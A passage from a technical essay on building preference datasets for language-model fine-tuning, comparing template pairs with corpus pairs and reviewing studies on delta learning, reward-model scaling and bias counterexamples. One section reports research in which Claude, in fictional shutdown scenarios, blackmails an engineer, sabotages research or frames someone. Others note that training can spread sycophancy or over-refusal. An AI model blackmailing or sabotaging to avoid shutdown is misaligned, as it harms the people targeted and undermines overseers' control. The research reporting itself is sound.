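DPO can change behaviour in other settings. Pandey used it to reduce sycophancy, and in experiments by Razin and colleagues it made refusals much rarer. In the Manacá project, SFT on 1,539 refusals, mixed with harmless and general examples, eventually worked. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful prompts, up from roughly 1 to 3% before the safety training. SFT directly raises the probability of the refusal's first token, and making the refusal more probable relative to another answer isn't enough to lower the SFT loss.

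### What separates the two outcomes

The same amount of learning can make a behaviour dominate a model's output or have no visible effect, depending on how likely the behaviour was before training. For example, if training raises the log-odds of an opening by 3 on every prompt, the opening may start most responses if it was already fairly common, but it will still seldom appear if it was very rare.

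| Probability before | Probability after | Most probable opening, against one alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | Changes |
| 1% | 17% | Stays the same |
| 0.1% | 2% | Stays the same |

Many tests have the model always write its most probable token. Such a test would show a complete reversal in the first row and no change in the other two, although the odds grew twentyfold in all three. Formatting habits probably belong near the top of this table, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold text and lists often. The refusals in the Manacá project belong near the bottom.

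Starting probability also matters when the model writes its own training answers, as in reinforcement learning, because a reward can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the sampled answers. If some answers mention goblins and the reward favours them, each round of training makes goblins more common in the next round's samples.

The rest of the training data affects the model's behaviour as much as the small set does. Format pairs set the model's format where the corpus contained no information about format, and refusals spread to harmless requests for which the training data contained few helpful answers. In both cases, the data had too few examples to counteract the small set. No study here measured how many contrary pairs that would take, so the 3.3% lean in the earlier toy calculation is only an illustration.

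How far the behaviour spreads then depends on how similar the model's representations of new prompts are to those of the training prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on one kind of bad example. When activations on test prompts overlapped more with those on training prompts, fine-tuning moved the two sets of activations in more similar directions. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' formula, which includes the inner product of prompt embeddings. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models for the secret-word game shifted activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral ones. Most of the effect stayed close to the training topic, but if the shift there is large, one about a quarter of its size on neutral prompts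 can still be noticeable.

Under these conditions, the two behaviours that source A teaches carry different risks. The model probably opens some answers with "No" already, and few corpus pairs affect that choice, so the opening could spread after very little training. Corrections of beliefs that users mention in passing may be much rarer at the start. The author can check by sampling 50 answers to such prompts before training. If none contains a correction, a round of SFT on corrections is a sensible first step, because the preference pairs alone might produce an excellent margin without changing the model's answers.

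## What more pairs add, and what variety adds

A developer with 200 working template pairs and a week to improve the set could put new fillings into the old templates, write new templates, or take pairs from a corpus. Each option adds pairs, but the benefits differ. A larger set can average out wrong labels and irrelevant differences between answers, and cover more situations.

### Noise and coverage

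Averaging over a few dozen pairs with the same lesson removes nearly all the label noise. If each label is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 11 labels on the same question is right 97% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 99.7% of the time.

Coverage grows more slowly. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a particular kind of mistake, such as a wrong belief about a medicine. A random sample of 200 prompts has an 18% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 6,000 has a 99.8% chance. For a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the chances are 2% and 45%.

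A simple formula separates the two benefits. Treat the training set as an estimate of how strongly the model should prefer correcting a user to agreeing. The set covers $K$ situations with $m$ pairs each. The right strength varies between situations with standard deviation $\tau$, each pair adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all pairs share an error $b$. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

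$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Km}$$

More fillings increase only $m$, so they shrink only the last term. In the table, $\tau = 1$ and $b = 0$. The template pairs have $\sigma = 0.5$, which matches the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier for source A. The corpus pairs are four times as noisy, and each comes from a different situation.

| Training set | Error from limited coverage | Error from noise | Total |
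|---|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 10 fillings each | 0.0500 | 0.0013 | 0.0513 |
| 20 templates, 300 fillings each | 0.0500 | 0.00004 | 0.0500 |
| 200 templates, 1 filling each | 0.0050 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 |
| 6,000 corpus pairs | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |

As in the earlier calculation of effective sample size, extra fillings barely help, but spreading the same 200 pairs over 200 templates reduces the error by 88%. The corpus has the lowest error despite its noise. However, a shared error of 0.3, for instance from a judge that rates agreeable answers too highly, would add 0.09 to the total, more than any figure in the table, and adding pairs from the same source would not remove it.

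### More pairs from the same prompts

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) compared training on new examples with repeating old ones. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to current models. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. After two passes through 283,000 SFT examples, the model had an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances false positives and false negatives) of 86.2. After 20 passes through a tenth of the data, it had about 82.9. Both runs processed 566,000 examples, so the gap comes from the number of distinct examples.

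Each preference pair started with the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet. The chosen answer was Shakespeare's own continuation, and the rejected answer was the model's. New continuations were scored by chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with a reference.

| Pairs | Different prompts | Best gain over SFT | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, from sonnets already used in SFT | 97 | +0.19 | 2 |
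| 65, from unused sonnets | 65 | +0.28 | 4 |
| 325, from unused sonnets | 65 | 0 | 0 |

With 325 pairs, no checkpoint improved on the starting model. Feng and Yang call this a collapse and blame the repeated prompts. But the 65-pair set had no more variety, so the comparison shows the effect of pairing each prompt's chosen answer with five rejected answers instead of one.

The larger set also gave the model about 41 updates per epoch, compared with 9 for the smaller one. The extra updates alone don't explain the failure, because the 65-pair run did best after about 36 updates. The rejected answers may also have contributed. The smaller sets used the lowest-scoring candidate that passed a filter, while the larger set used the "top five", which may have been closer to Shakespeare's text. Repeated sampling from one checkpoint also gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.28, as large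 as the best gain. The experiment gives little reason to expect extra pairs on the same prompts to help, but it is weak evidence that they do harm.

### Reward models trained on millions of pairs

Evidence about very large sets comes mainly from reward models. The Skywork-Reward models of 2024 used about 80,000 curated pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used those pairs to seed a collection of 40 million, of which they kept 26 million. The table compares the two generations' average scores on seven benchmarks and their accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench.

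| Reward model | Pairs | Average score | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version, 8 billion parameters | About 80,000 | 69.1 | 49.3 |
| V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 26 million | 70.9 | 54.8 |
| V2, 8 billion parameters | 26 million | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| V2, 8 billion, with relabelled pairs | Up to 40 million | 88.6 | 93.5 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because curation and training settings changed along with the number of pairs. An experiment on an early version of the collection comes closer to isolating it. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the seed model, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

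If the uncurated labels had contained only independent errors, 12 million pairs should have averaged them out. Probably either the labels shared errors, because language models had produced many of the labels, or the pairs kept covering the same situations. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed also improved the reward model (last row of the table), so the filter must often have been correct to reject the original labels.

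The curation began with eight rounds of human and machine labelling. In each round, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on pairs that people had checked. They then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to the test pairs, and took more of them where the reward model had done badly. If the model gave the correct answer a winning probability $p$, the number of similar pairs was

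$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up. A test pair that the model judged correctly with 90% confidence brought in one new pair, one at 60% brought in four, and a misjudged pair brought in eight. The additions therefore went to the situations that the model handled worst. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. This stage produced about a million pairs, and reward models then helped to check the remaining tens of millions automatically.

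The human labels mattered most. In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. More careful labeling also helped. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the seed model by 0.4 points. When annotators also had written guidance for each pair and could use search engines and other tools, their labels improved it by 3.2 points.

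#### Abilities that improve with more preferences

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, instead of annotators. In each pair, the answer with more net votes was the chosen one. They trained reward models of three sizes on 15 million pairs and tracked the loss on three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
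|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting well-written answers with errors or off-topic content | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective: picking the correct answer in mathematics, coding and similar tasks | No improvement | Mixed | Improves |
| Subjective: matching the preferences of people or of GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Correcting a false belief draws on all three abilities. These results suggest that more pairs should help a reward model detect when a fluent answer repeats the user's mistake. The model may need to be large to learn which claims are true. More pairs won't settle how gentle the correction should be, because people disagree about that and the voters on one website may prefer a different tone than the assistant's users do.

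More data also weakened the reward model's shortcut of preferring longer answers. Early in training, the model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when the better answer was shorter. Accuracy on the longer-is-better pairs then stayed about level, while accuracy on the others rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model learned the majority pattern first and needed many exceptions to learn a better rule. A corpus contains such exceptions even if nobody planned them, but Source A has none, so a million more template fillings would not weaken its "No" shortcut.

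Training on a wider range of topics helped only slightly. A model trained only on the mathematics board scored 83.3 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 84.4 for the whole of Stack Exchange. Models trained on 800,000 pairs from Reddit or Quora scored 77.0 and 69.0 respectively, even though those sites cover everyday subjects. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences transfer across subjects. Vote quality probably matters too, since a mathematics answer with many votes is likely to be correct and clearly explained.

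Training on the large set of forum pairs first also helped when the model was later fine-tuned on a small set. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on three human-preference datasets, with and without this earlier training. On a test of well-written but flawed answers, the earlier training added 7.7 points when the dataset had about 7,000 pairs and 2.3 points when it had 800,000.

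### Learning from two mediocre answers

Good answers are expensive, which limits the size of most preference datasets. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) offers a way round this. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference (the "delta") between two weak answers, even if it already writes better ones.

They began with a trait that is easy to count, bold section headings. Before this training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per reply.

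| Training | Headings per reply afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's outputs more like the examples, while DPO moved them in the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected responses, far past the examples, until nearly every word became a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows the danger of template pairs that always differ in the same way. For example, a developer whose pairs prefer one polite phrase to none could get a model that uses dozens in a single response.

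The same method improved general ability. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model at least about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the remaining pairs. DPO on the pairs raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1.

The main experiment replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe with 271,000 prompts. The original chosen answers came from strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge at a cost of about $10,000. For the new data, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer, with no judge. The model trained on the new data averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the original data and 57.2 before DPO. Generating the new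 answers took about 6% of the computation. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the larger model's answer is better" on 80.5% of the pairs, and retraining on those labels gave an average of 62.9.

The level of the trained model helps reconcile this result with the seemingly contradictory finding by Pan and colleagues that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, a better chosen answer helped until it was about as good as the trained model's own answers, and helped little after that. The size of the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers also stopped mattering beyond about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale.

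Some differences between chosen and rejected answers even lowered performance. This happened when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both answers became less probable during that training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model being trained learned to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

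#### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input feature. We can picture a model's weights as an arrow and measure its skill by the cosine between its arrow and that of a perfect classifier. Call this cosine $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. Training pushes the student along the difference between the teachers' arrows, each scaled to length 1. This improves the student at first if

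$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

The left side is the useful part of the push. On the right, $s$ measures how much the push reinforces the student's existing errors. It is the inner product of two components perpendicular to the perfect arrow, one from the student's arrow and the other from the teachers' difference.

For a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ and two weaker teachers with $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha_r = 0.3$, the left side is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. If the errors of the student and both teachers point in unrelated directions, the right side has a typical size of 0.06 with 100 features, which could cancel much of the benefit. With 10,000 features, its typical size is about 0.006, so the student can learn from the weaker teachers. The right side shrinks because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular.

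The assumption that errors are unrelated is weak. Language models are trained on similar text and often on each other's answers, so the better teacher and the student may share faults. If the better teacher flatters users more than the worse one does, training on pairs of their answers pushes the student towards flattery.

### A bias that more pairs don't remove

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, develop this objection. Suppose the larger model uses a feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature and guesses when there is a tie picks the chosen answer with accuracy

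$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70% whether there are a thousand pairs or a million. The resulting error is part of the shared error $b$ in the earlier formula.

An average across subjects can hide the problem. If the larger model uses bullet points 40 percentage points more often in mathematics and 40 percentage points less often in conversation, and both subjects are equally common, bullet points are no help overall in predicting which model wrote a response. Within each subject they predict it with 70% accuracy, and a language model can easily tell the subjects apart.

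Using many generators helps because the same model can write the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another, so its style no longer predicts which answer was chosen. Some bias remains if better models share a trait, such as writing longer answers.

To test this, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from an existing OLMo 2 preference dataset and replaced the answers. Many models had written the original answers, and a language model had judged them. In each replacement dataset, one larger model wrote all the chosen answers and one smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. For OLMo2-1B, the original data raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the replacement datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average across several pairs of generators. Six other models also did worse with a single pair of generators than with the original data, and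 three of them ended up below their starting level.

The single-pair data looked better during training, with larger margins and more pairs in the right order, as we would expect if the models were learning the generators' styles. In most of the models tested, adding generators without a judge recovered part of the loss.

The conflict with the Tülu result remains unexplained. The size of the trained model can't be the whole reason, because both groups tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also used different prompts, generators and training settings, and any of these might matter. Until someone tests these differences separately, a developer who wants cheap pairs would do better to use several generators than to assume that one pair of models is a safe choice.

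A shared bias can concern content as well as style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophantic agreement from delta-learning pairs on neutral subjects. A developer could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic with a large, cheap corpus in which no user states a false belief.

### Where the gains level off

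*Olmo 3* combined delta-learning pairs with GPT-judged pairs from a pool of models and found that the two kinds of pairs complemented each other. The chosen answers in its delta pairs came from a 32-billion-parameter model, so they were not mediocre by the standards of the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. DPO raised that version's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.8% to 43.3% and its score on a mathematics benchmark from 65.1 to 79.6. The 32-billion-parameter version made similar gains but lost 3.2 points on safety tests.

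According to *Olmo 3*, the gains from DPO grew until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. The cause is unclear because, in a single pass over the data, more pairs also mean more updates. The decline could come from training for too long or from a bias that grows stronger with each update.

Smaller sets can be enough when the task is narrower. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) studied pairs of reasoning answers from a 32-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model. DPO on just the 1,000 pairs with the largest difference in reasoning quality helped. The top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as all 16,500, and better in some settings.

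Reward models kept improving with millions of pairs, while DPO reached a ceiling at 100,000. These results are compatible because a reward model has to rank whatever answers other models produce, including strange ones, so rare cases matter a great deal, while DPO adjusts a model that already writes acceptable answers. The best number of pairs also depends on the test. When Wang and colleagues used their largest reward model to pick the best of 256 answers, the results peaked at 600,000 training pairs on AlpacaEval but improved up to 10 million on Arena-Hard, whose judge was told to value conciseness.

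### A small set of advice with good reasons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the most striking result for a small, varied set. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from harming people in tests where it acts as an agent. In one fictional scenario, Claude learns that a company plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail an engineer. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases, averaged over the three scenarios.

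The experiments used SFT on data written entirely by models, and a developer tested its own models with its own scenarios. The table gives the rate of harmful actions after each kind of training.

| Training data | Approximate tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with safe answers picked by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better-reasoned answers | 30 million | About 3% |
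| A larger version of the same set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without the prompt rewriting | Not given | 2% |
| The same advice without the final answer rewriting | Not given | 19% |

The 15% came from about 10,000 transcripts, in all of which the assistant had passed up a harmful action much like those in the test. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model instead of the judge gave a worse result. Kutasov and colleagues think this model could not reliably recognise good behaviour in such scenarios, so a threshold on its scores could not select the right transcripts to train on.

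To get better answers, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt during sampling and removed it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act transparently and leave final decisions to people. With it, the model more often explained why the harmful action would be wrong, whereas earlier answers had tended to ignore the opportunity. Repeating some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't account for the improvement.

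The advice set is quite different from the test because the user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma, and the assistant only discusses it. In the published example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant explains the risks, proposes a tiered system and leaves the decision to the people responsible. That example has roughly 1,200 tokens, so 3 million tokens would be about 2,500 conversations of that length.

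Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the 85-million-token set, with 1/28 as much text. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment of situations unlike the three scenarios.

#### How much of this is due to variety

The advice set was varied, but in the rewriting experiments varied prompts were not enough. Without the last step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character, the rate was 19%, barely below the starting level, even though the dilemmas were just as varied. Leaving the prompts unrevised raised the rate to only 2%, a change within the margin of error. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the answers.

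Other results support variety more directly. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests fixed but varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Harmful actions in the three scenarios fell somewhat faster when the researchers mixed these versions with the plain ones. They also trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

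Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a developer who saw only the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. Source A runs the same risk because it tests only with questions that end in "That's right, isn't it?"

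To produce varied prompts, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude derive principles from the written guidance, list several types of prompt for each principle, and then invent scenarios for each type. A further pass checked for patterns that the generator overused, such as system prompts that began with "You are" and users who introduced themselves by name or wrote long, tidy messages. For other synthetic documents, the instructions banned common names such as Chen and Sarah, a more forceful response to the problem Neuwinger and colleagues had with the name Elena.

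Source A could use the same approach on a small scale. Fifty everyday tasks, from planning a party to repairing a bicycle, with four false beliefs for each, would give 200 prompts in which the mistake appears in the middle of a real request. Half of the prompts could contain a true belief instead. The number of pairs would stay the same, but the model could no longer recognise the cases by the form of the question.

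## Combining template pairs with corpus pairs

A developer who trains on both template pairs and corpus pairs has to decide how much influence each source gets. If the two files are simply merged, each source's influence depends on its size, and source A supplies 200 of the 6,200 pairs, or 3.2%.

### Passes, batch share and loss weight

The simplest way to control the mix is to change the number of passes over each source. If the developer repeats the 200 template pairs ten times during one pass through source B, the model trains on 2,000 template examples, counting repeats, and 6,000 corpus pairs. The templates then supply 25% of the updates but only about 3% of the distinct pairs.

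The developer can also fix the templates' share of each batch. With 8 template pairs and 24 corpus pairs in every batch of 32, one pass through source B takes 250 batches. Those batches use 2,000 template pairs, which is again ten passes through the templates. Once the sizes of the two sets are fixed, the share determines the number of passes. Fixing the share also makes training steadier, because if the developer merges and shuffles the files without repeats, about 35% of the batches contain no template pair.

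The last column of the next table uses the earlier toy calculation, in which half the corpus pairs favor the templates' direction and half oppose it. If the templates' share of the updates is $s$, training settles at a preference of $(1+s)/2$ for that direction.

| Template share of updates | Passes over the templates per pass over source B | Template pairs per batch of 32 | Preference for the templates' direction |
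|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 1 | 1 | 51.6% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 55% |
| 25% | 10 | 8 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 30 | 16 | 75% |

If the corpus pairs don't affect that direction, nothing limits how far the templates can move the model along it. By the earlier growth estimate, though, ten passes move the model only about three times as far as one.

The third way to strengthen the templates is to give their pairs more weight in the loss. Multiplying the loss of each template pair by 10 gives them 25% of the total weight in a single pass, without lengthening training. But their influence then varies from batch to batch. A batch without template pairs has none, while a batch with three gives them a weight of 30 against 29 for all the corpus pairs. Repeating the template pairs spreads the same influence over many small steps, so it's probably safer for a large increase.

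Training too strongly against one kind of error can increase the opposite kind. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) used DPO to refine a model that detects polarising text. After SFT, the model missed 158 cases and raised 137 false alarms. DPO on 330 pairs improved it slightly overall, with 132 misses and 155 false alarms. DPO on 721 pairs cut misses to 64 but raised false alarms to 274, and the F1 score fell below its level before DPO. The smaller set was a filtered version of the larger one, so pair quality may explain part of the difference. Source A could likewise lead a model to miss fewer false beliefs but "correct" more users who were right.

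### Limits on repeated material

A cap on pairs per template keeps one wording from dominating the dataset. Suppose the lightning template works with almost any false claim, so a language model generates 300 fillings for it, while the other 19 templates have 10 each. That template would make up 61% of the 490 pairs. A cap of 10 reduces its share to 5%. Alternatively, the developer can pick a template at random for each draw and then pick one of its fillings, which gives all the templates equal shares without discarding any fillings.

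Answers can repeat too, especially when the developer forms several pairs from each prompt. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a model that takes both images and text. For each question, other models wrote a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, and a judge scored 32 sampled answers against it. Yu and colleagues kept up to four pairs per question with the largest score gaps, but let each answer appear in at most two pairs.

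That limit means four pairs must include at least two different chosen answers and two different rejected ones. Without it, the best answer could be the chosen one in all four. Removing the limit lowered the average score on an in-house benchmark from 61.01 to 59.34, with the largest loss in reasoning. Choosing random pairs above the threshold, instead of those with the largest gaps, lowered the average by only 0.25 points. No repeated runs are reported, so the 1.67-point loss is only suggestive. In source B, the same limit would stop one excellent birthday schedule from appearing in many pairs.

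The developer can also combine answers written by different pairs of models. In experiments by Curci and colleagues, training one model on datasets from a single pair of generators raised its average score on seven benchmarks by 0.55 points. Using a few pairs of generators raised it by 0.79 points, and using a larger collection raised it by 1.45.

### The author's rule as a filter

The rubric study also suggests a way to combine the sources without adding any template pairs. Yu and colleagues compared two filters on answers sampled from the same model. Selecting pairs by the outcome of each answer lowered the average score on three visual question-answering tests from 81.14 to 75.82, while selecting them by rubric raised it to 82.69. The rubric filter required the chosen answer to meet nearly all the essential criteria and the rejected answer to clearly fail at least one or partly fail two.

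The rule behind source A's templates, that the assistant should correct the false belief, is already a suitable criterion. A judge could apply it to source B in place of a general score from 0 to 10. The birthday pair would then pass because its chosen answer mentions the studies on sugar and its rejected answer doesn't. Its two answers would still differ on games and food, but such differences should average out across many pairs. The evidence comes from questions about images, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

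### Counterexamples to a bias in the corpus

The developer can also add pairs that contradict a shortcut in the corpus. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) with four reward models already trained on about 80,000 pairs. They studied five biases: preferences for long answers, lists, technical jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

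Each bias was measured on 100 questions. For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had the marks of a rewrite. Three people judged each pair. The "skew" is how often a reward model prefers the biased version, and the "miscalibration" is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

Part of the cause was visible in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers used a list, the annotators had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. These percentages give a rough count of the counterexamples needed to balance the data. Among 1,000 pairs that differ in jargon, 544 would favour it and 456 would not, so 88 contrary pairs would even out the numbers. The same calculation for lists gives 310. An even split isn't always the right goal, because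 sometimes the answer with a list is better.

To make the new pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer showed the bias. They used GPT-4o to add the bias to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged. They trained each reward model on these pairs for three passes. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 examples from a corpus of real conversations to limit side effects. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

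| Bias | Pairs made | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

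Each set was about 1% the size of the original data. Averaged over the five biases, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. A combined set of 1,500 pairs targeting length, jargon and vagueness reduced all three biases but lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. For length, the skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people.

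The evidence is good for jargon and vagueness, but for sycophancy it's weak and hard to interpret. The reward models already preferred agreeable answers less often than people did, so a further reduction moved them away from the human majority. Bharadwaj and colleagues count this as overcorrection, though a developer who thinks people like agreement too much might welcome it.

The design also leaves some doubt about the cause. The rewritten answer was already the worse one before GPT-4o added the bias, so a reward model could order the new pair correctly on quality alone. No run used an equal number of unmodified pairs, which would have shown how much of the change came from extra training. The test pairs came from the same rewriting procedure as the training pairs. The published prompt for removing lists contains instructions to remove agreeable language instead. This may be only a printing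 error, but it would undermine the results for lists if that prompt was used.

The method would suit the running example well with a small change. The developer could take the chosen birthday schedule from source B and have a model rewrite only the remark about sugar so that it confirms the parent's belief. The original is the chosen answer, and the rewrite is the rejected one. The pair then combines the sharp contrast of a template with a realistic request, and both answers have the same games, food and tone. The set still needs requests in which the parent is right, for the same reason that MSafeTemp needs harmless counterparts. If the developer repeats the targeted pairs ten times, they need to repeat these counterexamples ten times too.

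### How much ordinary data to keep

Menezes and colleagues measured how the share of ordinary data changes the effect of a small safety set. They used SFT, not DPO. Menezes and colleagues kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to sensitive requests fixed, and added general instruction data until it made up between 10% and 60% of the mixture. They trained one model at each of six settings. Converted to counts, four of them gave these results:

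| General data in the mixture | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Over-refusal fell steeply as the share increased to 50%, then rose at 60%. Menezes and colleagues place the knee of the curve at 40 to 50% and recommend 40%. The improvement between 10% and 40% looks real, but the rise at 60% is a difference of only two prompts, which they acknowledge could be noise. They also compare settings by the harmonic mean of the safety rate and the share of harmless requests not refused, which is slightly higher at 60% (90.9) than at 50% (90.7). Because the number of refusals stayed fixed, the mixture also grew from about 2,000 to 4,500 examples, so the models trained for more steps at the higher shares.

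Training on more helpful answers also improved the model. General data made up about 48% of the mixture in two earlier versions of the same model, but the later one had 280 helpful answers instead of 145, with extra weight on a kind of request that the model had wrongly refused, such as how to help a friend in a crisis. Needless refusals fell from 8 to 4 of the 34 prompts, and refusals of harmful requests rose from 14 to 15 of 16. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that counterexamples close to the mistake help more than the same amount of unrelated text.

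The procedure for finding the right share is more useful than the number itself, since this doesn't imply that half of a preference dataset should be ordinary pairs. A developer could train on sources A and B with the templates at 3%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the updates, then plot wanted and unwanted corrections against the templates' share. Using several hundred test prompts of each kind would avoid the uncertainty of the original scan.

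### Order of training

If the templates come last, even a few steps can have a large effect, because no corpus pairs counteract them. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained in this order. Their targeted pairs made up about 1% of the reward models' total training data, but between three quarters and all of the data in the final stage. A shortcut learned from the templates can then spread to other inputs, and the developer has no later training to correct it.

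If the templates come first, later training on the corpus can weaken or erase their effect. In experiments by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, fixed refusals faded quickly under further fine-tuning, though with SFT rather than preference training. Mixing the two sources throughout training avoids the extremes of templates first and templates last, but it gives the templates less influence per step than a final stage of their own would.

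With DPO, the developer must also choose which model to use as the reference after the corpus stage. If the developer makes a fresh copy of the model at that point, every implicit margin returns to zero, so each template pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With the original reference, pairs that the corpus stage already taught start with less weight. The new reference also keeps the model closer to what it learned from the corpus. Yu and colleagues split their data into three parts and updated the reference after each. This scored 61.01, compared with 59.27 for a single stage, again without repeated runs.

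A reasonable compromise is to train on most of the corpus first and save some for the end. The developer could hold back 600 pairs from source B and mix them with the 200 template pairs in a final stage of 25 batches. In a single pass, the templates would supply 25% of that stage's updates, with the corpus pairs included to limit the damage from shortcuts. Wang and colleagues found that a large forum dataset was good preparation for a small human one, but they didn't test the reverse order. No published work seems to have compared the possible orders for template pairs.

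### Checking whether the model learned the template

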